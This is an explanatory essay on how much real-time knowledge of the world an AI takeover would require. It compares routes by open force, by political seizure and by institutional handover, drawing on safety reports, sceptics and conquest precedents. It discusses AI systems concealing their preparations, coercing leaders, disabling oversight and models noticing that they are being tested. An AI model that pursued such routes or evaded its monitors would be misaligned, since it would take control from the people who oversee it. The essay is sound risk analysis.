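# How much real-time world modeling an AI takeover would require

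## What a takeover is and what it would mean to track the world in real time

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains power over human institutions and humans cannot take it back. Writers on AI safety have argued at length about whether anyone could build such a system and whether its goals would conflict with people's. They have said much less about what it would have to know about the world while it acted, and how recent that knowledge would have to be. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the extinction. Kaveh suspects that the people who write these scenarios are applying the idea of hacking a computer to the physical world, where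 an attacker would have to "predict the unpredictable" and coordinate across the globe without anyone noticing the preparations.

How much real-time tracking a takeover requires affects which AI systems could attempt one and whether anyone would notice beforehand. If success requires a broad picture, updated hourly, of where forces are, which officers obey whom, and what supplies exist, then only a system with access to a great many sensors and databases could try. Getting that access would probably leave traces, because the owners of the satellites and databases can check who uses them. If a few slow-changing facts are enough, a system would not need that access, and the difficulty of tracking the world in real time would offer no protection. Even if a takeover does require extensive data, institutions may already have given it to the system for ordinary reasons, and heavy use of it would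 then look like normal work.

### Takeover and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of evidence produced with guidance from over 100 experts, comes closest to an official definition. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Takeover is narrower. A model that copied itself onto servers nobody could find, and then did nothing, would be out of control but would have no power over a government or an army.

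Bengio and colleagues also separate active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling oversight or hiding what they do. In the passive kind, people adopt AI so broadly and rely on it so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. Passive loss of control is a takeover in this report's sense only once AI systems have the power and people cannot take it back. A ministry that follows bad advice from software out of habit has not been taken over if it can still change its supplier. But such dependence could give AI systems the access they would need for a later, active takeover attempt.

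Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe, active scenarios: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Knowledge of the world falls partly under capability and partly under environment, because it depends on what a system can work out and on which data sources people connect to it.

### Three families of scenario

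In a takeover by open force, an AI system defeats armed forces or leaves them unable to fight. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes two ways it might get the weapons to do so. It could take over equipment that militaries already own. In the most common version, this means AI-enabled drones that militaries have let it control. Or it could manufacture its own weapons, in automated factories or with the help of people it had persuaded. Either way, it would face opponents who move, hide and shoot back. Steckler, who has commanded a US attack helicopter company, considers such scenarios improbable because they require so many unlikely events to happen together.

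A political seizure works like a coup. Plotters usually need only part of the army to obey them and most of the rest to stay in barracks. In the closest equivalent on Steckler's list, an AI threatens, extorts or cajoles political or military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and their subordinates comply. The most important facts to know are about who will obey, and there may be few of them. Small groups of outsiders, including the conquistadors, have overthrown rulers of countries they hardly knew.

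In a handover, institutions give AI systems access, data and authority because doing so is useful, until at some point they can no longer manage without them, so no attack is needed. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses critical infrastructure as its example and asks readers to look at the present world and "play the video forward", with no convenient miracles on humanity's behalf. The families can also overlap, since a handover can prepare the way for force. Steckler quotes the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra on a future in which companies give more and more work to AI agents until governments and militaries may depend on them fully. In Cotra's account, that dependence then makes it possible to seize "hard power".

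### Preparing, seizing, holding

Each kind of takeover involves preparing to seize power, seizing it and holding it, and the need for information changes between these phases.

A plotter usually has time while preparing, and can take a week to correct a wrong belief about a supply route. But it needs to know quickly whether anyone has noticed. Kaveh thinks much of the difficulty lies in staying unnoticed, since moving enough material around the world takes a long time and is hard to conceal. Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which the AI kills humanity in 2030, when its build-out of factories and solar panels has grown to the point where people are in the way.

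Seizing power takes comparatively little time, but information goes out of date quickly during it because the seizure itself causes officers to switch sides, units to move and communications to fail. Holding power has no fixed end. Whoever has taken over must notice resistance as it forms, and must also keep electricity, food and repairs going unless others continue to do this for them. An argument that a takeover needs little information may therefore be right about the seizure but wrong about the years that follow.

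### World models and an AI's knowledge of itself

A world model, as used here, is an agent's running internal picture of outside events, which it uses to predict and act. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions in it before acting. The paper gives the example of a wildfire commander who wants to know which roads are passable, which hospitals are reachable and where the power grid will fail next. Separate forecasts exist for each, but conditions change faster than analysts can track. A world model would combine these forecasts into one continuously updated picture.

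AI companies also use the term "world model" for programs that generate explorable scenes from a text prompt. Zhang and colleagues call these programs renderers and warn that they are designed for plausibility more than truth. A renderer can produce a convincing version of a real harbour without any information about which ships are there.

The term "situational awareness" is similarly confusing. Soldiers use it to mean knowing what is happening around them. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean an AI system's ability to access and use information about itself, how people can modify it, and the context in which it runs. They give examples from OpenAI's o3 model, which during evaluations produced reasoning that raised the possibility that it was being tested. A model can do this without knowing current facts about the wider world, such as where warships are. Their table of seven capabilities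 relevant to loss of control, which they call non-exhaustive, includes deception and autonomous replication but not a current picture of the outside world. Some facts, such as who monitors the system and who could switch it off, are about both the system's own situation and the outside world.

### From a radar echo to a decision

Keeping a world model current is a cycle. An agent senses, fuses what it has sensed into one picture, decides, acts, and updates the picture with the results. Engineers have several schemes for this cycle. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) includes the American strategist John Boyd's loop (observe, orient, decide, act) among them, but describes the model of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body, as the de facto standard. That model concerns the fusing step. Steinberg,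 Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped to develop it, define data fusion as combining data to estimate the state of something, which may be as small as a signal or as large as a whole political situation.

Their model has levels, and a German air raid on England in 1940 shows what each involves. Radar stations on the coast picked up an echo, and turning it into a usable measurement is the lowest level, the assessment of signals. According to Imperial War Museums' *Battle of Britain* (2020), a guide to the operations block at Duxford airfield, the stations reported the raid's size, direction and height to Fighter Command's headquarters, and the Observer Corps took over the tracking once the aircraft were over land. Each radar station had its own errors, so two stations could place the same formation in different spots. Staff in a filter room judged which reports belonged together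 and gave the formation a single track number. The raid was then a single object on a map, with a number of aircraft, a height and a heading.

The next level up concerns situations, meaning relations between objects. Examples are whether the smaller formation behind the bombers is their escort or a separate raid, and which British squadrons are near enough and ready to fly. Radar does not show whether one formation is escorting another. In his NATO keynote address, *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg stresses that most relations of interest have to be inferred, and that facts about single entities are not enough to infer them; for example, knowing that a man is healthy, wealthy and wise does not reveal whom he married.

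The next level covers intentions and outcomes. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *WWII RAF Sector Clock* explains that the staff at the map could see where each formation was heading and estimate its likely targets. Steinberg treats a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent, and sensors never detect intent. A further level covers the system's estimate of its own condition, such as whether one station's reports have become unreliable.

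A group controller then had as little as two minutes to analyse the picture and choose a response, according to Battle of Britain Bunker's *Virtual Resources*. The chosen sector sent up its fighters, a controller guided the pilots by radio, and new reports replaced the old ones on the table. If one step was missing, the others could be wasted. In December 1939 a German radar detected British bombers an hour from their target, but its operators had no way to tell the fighter pilots. More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half found the bombers. Software such as the US military's Maven Smart System now does some of the same work.

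*Reclassifying Fusion*, a paper that proposes a replacement for these levels, counts at least ten naming conventions in use at once, so "Level 2" can mean quite different things. The plain words "objects", "situations" and "intentions" are less ambiguous. The levels also don't have to be worked through in numerical order. Steinberg and colleagues point out that machine-learning methods may infer a situation directly from raw measurements, so an AI system would not have to follow the filter room's order of work.

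### How many, how precise, how fresh, how far ahead

"Real-time world modeling" combines four quantities that can vary separately: how many things an agent must track, how precisely it must know them, how recent its data must be, and how far ahead it must predict. For example, a plan might require rough knowledge of everything or exact knowledge of three people. Gutiérrez and colleagues define the quality of information as its fitness for a particular purpose, and treat accuracy and completeness as separate dimensions of it.

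The amount to track grows fastest when it includes relations between things. Steckler puts the US military at over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. The bases alone form about 281,000 pairs, and in principle any pair might have a relation that matters. Most pairs don't, and much of the skill in fusion is working out with little effort which ones can be ignored.

Data age, the time since someone last checked a fact against the world, is a simple measure of freshness. Imperial War Museums explain that the wall clock in the Duxford operations room had red, blue and yellow triangles at five-minute intervals. Plotters used arrows in the matching colour, so everyone in the room could see how long a plot had been in place. Steinberg's notation makes time part of each unit of information, along with a relation, the entities that stand in it, a place and a probability.

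The faster something changes, the more the age of a report about it matters. Suppose a station locates a bomber formation to within *d* miles, the formation flies at *v* miles an hour, the report is *a* hours old, and the fighters need another *h* hours to arrive. A controller who doesn't know the formation's course can say only that it will be within *d* + *v*(*a* + *h*) miles of the plotted point when the fighters get there. If the error is 2 miles, the speed is 200 miles an hour, the report is 5 minutes old and the flight takes 10 minutes, that distance is 52 miles. A more accurate radar could remove at most 2 of those miles. Knowing that bombers tend to hold a steady course would help much more, so good prediction can substitute for fresh data. A barracks doesn't move, so *v* is zero and a year-old map is good enough.

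Information about loyalties and orders also goes out of date, even though they don't move. Suppose a plan fails if any one of *n* facts has changed, and each fact changes at random, independently of the others, about once every *T* days. If the planner checked them all *a* days ago, the chance that they all still hold is exp(−*na*/*T*). With 100 facts that last 1,000 days on average, that chance is 37 per cent if the data is ten days old and 90 per cent if it is one day old. With five such facts, it is 95 per cent with ten-day-old data. These figures only illustrate how a plan that depends on fewer facts can tolerate older data, because real facts are not independent and a plan with some margin for error can still work if a few of them change.

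The table compares the three families on the four quantities, mainly for the seizing phase. It is meant to help organise the question, and its entries are starting guesses rather than findings.

| Family | How many things | How precisely | How fresh | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open force | Very many: units, weapons, supplies, its own machines | Close positions for whatever moves | Minutes to hours | Hours for a battle, months for production |
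| Political seizure | Fewer: the people whose obedience decides the outcome | Rough on places, fine on loyalties | Hours on the day, weeks beforehand | The next few reactions of others |
| Handover | As many as the institutions themselves track | As good as their own records | As fresh as the data they supply | Years, but only in outline |

The handover row differs from the others because the institutions would collect most of the information. There could be as much of it as in a war, but the AI system would need to predict little beyond whether the institutions would still want to use it. In the political row, the system would mainly need to track loyalties, which people have reason to conceal. Steinberg writes that "allegiance is a matter of estimation" when discussing sources that may have their own agendas.

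## The case that takeover scenarios underestimate the information needed

People who expect a superintelligence to win often compare it with a chess engine, since a spectator can be sure that a far stronger player will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Kaveh thinks this comparison ignores "the friction of empirical reality". Chess players see the whole board and know what every piece can do, whereas an AI trying to overpower a state would start with a partial view and would often have to try an action to find out whether it was possible. Most sceptics have made this case against takeover by open force, which appears to need the most information.

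### Taking weapons from an army

Steckler accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI might want to seize power, but doubts that it could defeat or deter armed forces, or that people would be careless enough to let it gain that ability.

The argument begins with existing weapons, which soldiers guard and operate themselves and mostly keep disconnected from the internet. Steckler's helicopter company alone had about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The drones that armies now call AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and run narrow software, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. So an AI could seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with autonomous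 weapons that are still theoretical.

Armies replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), which uses autonomous drones as a case study, Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks that slow change. During the delay, governments and the public would learn more about AI risk. Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, and bases the conclusion on "the compounding unlikelihood" of all the necessary events.

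The table shows that few of these steps are mainly about information. Its last column is an interpretation, since Steckler doesn't sort the obstacles this way.

| Step | Main obstacle | Where information matters |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wants to seize power | Motive | It doesn't |
| It gains control of existing weapons | Access | Equipment that is offline also sends out no data about itself |
| The military buys autonomous weapons | Engineering, money and bureaucracy | Very little |
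| Nobody intervenes in the meantime | Time | The AI has to know whether anyone suspects it |
| Or leaders order their forces to stand down, and the forces comply | Authority | The AI has to know who will obey whom |

However, lack of access also makes information harder to get. If a helicopter has no network connection, a distant AI system can't check directly where it is, whether it has fuel or whether its crew is nearby. The system would have to find out from satellites, maintenance records or people, and some of those sources are online.

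Military staff have taken up AI for office work much faster than Steckler's examples of slow procurement would suggest. The Pentagon's internal generative AI platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 per cent of the defence workforce, about six months after its launch, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). These users had built 100,000 custom agents and processed over 11 million documents. In February 2026, according to the national security publication Lawfare, the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk. Less than 24 hours later, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model when it began operations in Iran.

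An AI trying to learn the condition of an army would want its supply tables, personnel files and intelligence summaries. Staff could give a model access to those long before anyone fields an autonomous replacement for the tank, though this access wouldn't let the model control a tank. Steckler's evidence about slow procurement is therefore a good reason to expect military hardware to stay out of an AI's reach for some time, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the information.

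The argument from compounding unlikelihood also depends on how the probabilities combine. If a route to power has six independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole route has a 12 per cent chance. But Steckler lists three broad routes, and if each independently had a 12 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would work is 31 per cent. Neither the steps nor the routes are actually independent. An AI capable enough to manage one step would probably do better at the others, which raises the figure for a single route, while a flaw common to all three routes would lower the combined figure. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long list of obstacles isn't enough to show that a takeover is unlikely without also counting the ways around them.

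### Planning further ahead than anyone can predict

Even with good access, an AI would have to predict the results of its actions. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that superior intelligence helps much less with this than people assume. They accept that AI will surpass humans in many creative and technical fields, including hacking, and that someone may build an AI that pursues plans over years, but they doubt that such an AI would have a decisive advantage.

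Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals would face people equipped with what they call short-term AI, meaning systems that do a bounded job, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, whose results others can judge. Humans would lose control, they say, only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several key domains. Otherwise the defenders could use tools of comparable strength that have no plans of their own.

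The planner's remaining advantage would have to come from better strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns. They compare strategy with weather forecasting. Large computer models predict the next few days far better than simple rules do, but errors grow as the forecast extends, and eventually the best model does no better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect human affairs to behave similarly, because many hard-to-predict people react to one another. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises concentrating on questions of middling difficulty and skipping those that a simple rule can answer or that no amount of effort can.

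Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. If fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, around 3 standard deviations above the mean. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the scores show that boards and voters also select for other things, and they are no evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

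Barak and Edelman illustrate the difference with two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms the managers can check, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that it can justify only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, so the board has to trust it blindly. They think boards would rarely accept this, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

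Long plans are also hard to practise. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, a system that learns only from final success will rarely succeed and so will have little to learn from. With a 2 per cent risk per step, 13 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004 per cent get through 500. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but nobody can return a country to an earlier state to try another plan. A system might still learn the parts of a long plan separately, on shorter tasks, and combine them. Barak and Edelman also wrote when reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train general-purpose models, which weakens this part of the argument.

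A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. The objection is fair, since their evidence concerns what usually happens. Their argument also matters more for years of secret preparation and decades of rule, which lie well beyond the range in which anyone forecasts well, than for a two-day seizure, which may fall within the range in which skill and data help most.

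The claim about the opponents also has a weak point, because it assumes that short-term systems are trustworthy and that people will be content with them. Barak and Edelman say that such systems by design can't have long-term goals, but they acknowledge in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce some. If it did, the defenders would be relying on tools with their own aims. If the assumption holds, the case is considerably stronger, because better AI would improve the defenders' understanding of events as well as the attacker's.

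### Finding out what nobody knows yet

In many scenarios the AI invents new technology, which requires discovering facts that nobody knows yet, rather than keeping up with facts that somebody already knows, such as where troops are. Ajeya Cotra has described AI scientists achieving decades of innovation in months. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, imagined a large population of AIs on property where they are safe from shutdown, earning money, recruiting human allies and developing weapons. In a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, the AI designs self-replicating machines and needs only an unwitting human helper to make the first ones.

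Sceptics reply that these accounts treat research as mostly thinking. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching rise in the rate of scientific or economic progress. This suggests that something other than brainpower limits progress, plausibly data and instruments. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in about a day by playing against itself under known rules, but a scientist can't get experimental results that way. Large projects are slow even when the science is well understood. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

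Defenders of the scenarios say that experience with human engineers is a poor guide. Someone who knows a video game perfectly can finish it many times faster than a good player, even without exploiting bugs. Intelligence and experiment can partly substitute for each other, so a much more intelligent system might need far fewer trials. If ten technologies would each give it a decisive advantage, it would need only one in which careful reasoning can replace most of the testing. This argument has the same form as the objection to Barak and Edelman, and it is hard to answer with examples of slow projects because only the fastest one matters.

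The disagreement over persuasion is similar. Sceptics point out that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence and past victories. An AI that relied on a human front man would depend on his loyalty, and one that relied on money could have its accounts frozen. Barak and Edelman doubt that a large advantage in intelligence helps much with persuasion. Humans are much more intelligent than dogs, for example, but often can't persuade them to give up a bone. But history has many examples of people who ruled through someone else without holding a title. Sceptics have also asked where an AI would learn to handle people. That doubt is weaker now, since language models train on much of what people have written and then talk with millions of them.

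Both sides have little evidence, and some defenders of the scenarios say so. There is military science, research on winning elections, and a small literature on seizing power in dictatorships, but no field studies the general question of how one agent among many gains influence until it can't be stopped. This gap counts equally against confident scenarios and confident dismissals of them.

### A model of slow experiments

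Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to make the research bottleneck precise. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, splits an agent's competence into three parts:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

*I* is intelligence, or how well the agent picks out ideas worth testing. *K* is its knowledge for the task, and *C* is control, the set of actions it can carry out. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term is what the agent achieves by discovering things, the second is what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third is what it can do with authority alone.

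Under Luuk's formula, a superintelligence with *I* = 1 but only 0.1 each of knowledge and control would have a competence of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12. Full knowledge would raise that to 0.3, while full control, with knowledge still at 0.1, would raise it to 1.2. Luuk offers the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so only the ordering of these results is meaningful. That ordering follows from the choice of formula, in which control multiplies every term and intelligence multiplies only one.

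Luuk counts as knowledge whatever the agent can read with its initial permissions. Breaking into a database counts as gaining control, and learning anything else requires measurement or experiment. For those experiments Luuk derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed things up. An agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a fraction *r* would pay off. With probability *b* it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. For two agents with intelligence *b*₁ and *b*₂, the speedup is

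(*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*) / (*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*)

Luuk uses *b*₁ = 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and *b*₂ = 0.1 for an ordinary one. If one idea in ten is good (*r* = 0.1), the superintelligent agent chooses well with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the ordinary agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The speedup is the ratio of the two, about 4.8. If half the ideas are good, it falls to about 1.7. As good ideas become very rare, it approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

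The ceiling is the ratio of the two intelligence levels that Luuk chose, so it is less informative than it sounds. An ordinary agent with *b*₂ = 0.0009 would give a ceiling of 1,000. The formula doesn't determine which value of *b*₂ describes human researchers.

Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations in which agents search for improvements among 100 real ideas, usually mixed with useless ones. Some ideas can be tested only after others have succeeded. A test takes one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Some runs add mandatory approvals at ten important points. The table shows the average time to find every available improvement when agents start with 10 per cent of the relevant knowledge and useless ideas outnumber real ones nine to one.

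| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the physical setting, the superintelligent agent is nearly nine times faster than the ordinary agent, but it still takes more than ten times as long as the ordinary agent takes in the digital setting. A perfect agent, which always makes the best available choice, needs 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Once an agent no longer runs useless tests, more intelligence can't save more time, and progress depends on what Luuk calls "how quickly reality can decide" between ideas. In the digital setting, approvals slow the superintelligent agent almost fivefold but the ordinary agent by only about 60 per cent, because the ordinary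 agent was already spending most of its time on useless tests.

The simulation's results depend on assumptions that it can't test. Luuk set the cost of a physical test at 100 for every agent, so slow tests were bound to limit progress. The simulation can't show how slow such tests are in practice or whether a superintelligence could invent faster ones. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out better instruments, competition between developers, and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk also accepts that an AI could learn and act very quickly in purely digital matters, and recommends requiring physical keys or several people's approval for critical digital actions.

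The model has two further limits as a guide to real-time tracking. Its agents search a fixed landscape, with no opponent who moves or hides. Luuk also assumes that an agent that has acquired enough knowledge keeps it through the remaining steps. That is reasonable for knowledge of a chemical reaction but wrong for a submarine's position or a general's loyalty, which can change. The model therefore describes discovery, which a takeover that used existing weapons or authority might not need. Such a takeover would still need some testing, because the surest way to learn whether an officer will join a plot is to ask, and asking the wrong one could expose the plan.

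### Extinction and takeover

RAND, an American research organisation, asked the more extreme question of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

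The RAND team found no plausible way to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, because even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. It couldn't rule out pathogens, although an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberately heating the planet with very strong greenhouse gases could in principle make it uninhabitable, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as finding it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this.

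The team concluded that in all three cases an AI could succeed only if it had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI might one day kill everyone.

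Two of the tasks depend on a current picture of the world, although that isn't among the four. An AI has to know who is watching to hide its actions, and where the last survivors are to hunt them down. Finding every small group of people in hiding may require more information than any other task in these scenarios, but only an AI trying to leave no survivors would need to do it.

Critics of the RAND report object to its focus on extinction, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. On 14 May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, by one count, and the Dutch commander surrendered that evening on behalf of a country of about 9 million. That is roughly one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, although the ratio leaves out the four days of fighting beforehand, and the Dutch had good reason to believe the threat that Utrecht would be next. The example still shows that taking control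 can require far less than killing everyone. The Germans needed to know who could order a surrender and what would persuade him, but they didn't need to locate 9 million people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to pursue extinction. The critics also object that the report covers only three methods, and that a superintelligence might think of others.

*Infinite Potential*, by RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also describes exercises built around a "robot insurgency", a crisis short of extinction. Participants prioritized rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. This suggests that people responding to a takeover attempt would also lack information they need, so a fair assessment has to compare the AI's ignorance with theirs.

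### What the sceptics would have to show

Some people who worry about AI takeover agree that its difficulty matters a great deal. Classic analyses of the risk, according to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, lean heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI would have to weigh the chance of failing against what it might gain by behaving well. So the sceptics needn't prove takeover impossible for their argument to be useful. To establish that the demand for information is a serious barrier, though, they would have to show the following:

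- The *easiest* route to power needs a lot of information. Steckler's examples and Luuk's model mostly concern weapons and inventions, and say much less about a political seizure.
- The necessary facts change quickly, or people conceal them well. Otherwise an AI could collect them at leisure during the preparation.
- The AI can't make up for poor foresight by watching what happens and correcting its course. Barak and Edelman's argument concerns long plans fixed in advance, and is weaker against short ones that the AI keeps revising.
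- The AI can't get the information through ordinary work that people have asked it to do.
- Its opponents, with their own AI tools, would understand events at least as well and could act on what they knew in time.
- These conditions will still hold when AI systems are much more capable and armies have replaced more of their equipment.

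## The case that low-information strategies can work, from conquests and coups

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had heard rumours of a rich empire inland but knew little about its armies or politics. He ruled it about two years later. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses this conquest and two others to argue that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances, even if it started with "very little data about the world". If this argument is right, sceptics can't assume that the easiest route to power requires a detailed picture of events.

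### Three small forces

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples to others' claim that an AI starting in a laboratory, with hardly any money, would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else. His figures are in the table.

| Conqueror | Own force | Opponent | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the landing | An empire of several million people, with a capital of over 200,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors by the final assault |
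| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | A larger empire, in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic | Some of the Inca generals, then puppet rulers |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Much richer states, some of them with more cannons than he had | Local allies, and more support from home than the other two |

Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso wanted only the strategic ports, not whole empires. According to Kokotajlo, all three had to learn important things along the way, such as where local power lay, who was in conflict with whom and what weapons the other side had. Cortés knew the least, since the Spanish had discovered the Americas only a few decades earlier.

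Kokotajlo credits the victories partly to technology, but thinks the advantage was modest. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he notes that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some military historians think the advantage was much larger, and that horses, steel and disciplined formations, most of them very old in Europe and Asia, would have given almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas.

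His other explanation is strategic and diplomatic skill, which he traces to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

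This suggests that "very little data" describes the conquistadors' local knowledge but not their general knowledge. They arrived with a good idea of how rulers treat strangers and how subject peoples feel about tribute, and such knowledge goes out of date slowly. A language model would start with plenty of it. In Kokotajlo's own, more extreme AI example, a system escapes from training having inferred only a few general facts about its creators. Cortés's success is weaker evidence for that case, because he never had to work out from scratch what people are like.

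Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. He based the original essay mostly on Wikipedia, but says his overall opinion didn't change after he read some history books.

### Interpreters and allies

Cortés could not speak to the people he meant to conquer. He depended on Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck years earlier, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. At first, Malintzin translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish. Malintzin soon learned Spanish, and she could also explain what a speech or a gift meant.

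Historians such as Matthew Restall and Camilla Townsend give interpreters and native allies a much larger part in the conquest than older accounts did. Kokotajlo's figures support this view, since they put Spaniards at between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the army that attacked the Aztec capital in 1521. The rest came from the region and knew its roads, food supplies and quarrels, and many had fought the Aztecs before. Cortés himself understood Mexico poorly, but his allies knew it in detail, so he relied on their information rather than doing without it.

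Relying on allies greatly reduces what a leader has to know. Cortés needed to find out which cities resented Aztec rule and what each wanted in return for help. That was still a lot of political tracking, since some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined him and later left. But he didn't need to maintain up-to-date knowledge of the whole empire himself.

It also gives the lenders influence. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk cited Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and were looking for allies against their rivals. Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés after his worst defeat, was already considering revolt. The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries in a local war, and they kept a favoured status afterwards. The Spanish came to dominate all their allies only later,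 by breaking the treaties they had signed. Another reader pointed out that in parts of Africa and Brazil, where there was no central government to capture, local peoples played the Europeans off against each other.

Critics also argue that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro's conquest began, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, the disease apparently arrived with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had taken the emperor hostage. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, that smallpox also killed Cortés's native allies, and that even an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. The last reply is the weakest, because a state that has lost so many people may also have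 lost the officials who collect reports and pass on orders. The epidemics may therefore have helped the conquistadors by leaving their opponents badly informed and disorganised.

### The expeditions that failed

In the original essay, Kokotajlo claims that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". When someone at his talk asked about failures, he estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Counting the two great successes there, the success rate would be 14 to 25 per cent. He does not count these parties as evidence against his claim, since the Americas had no other empires of that size for them to conquer.

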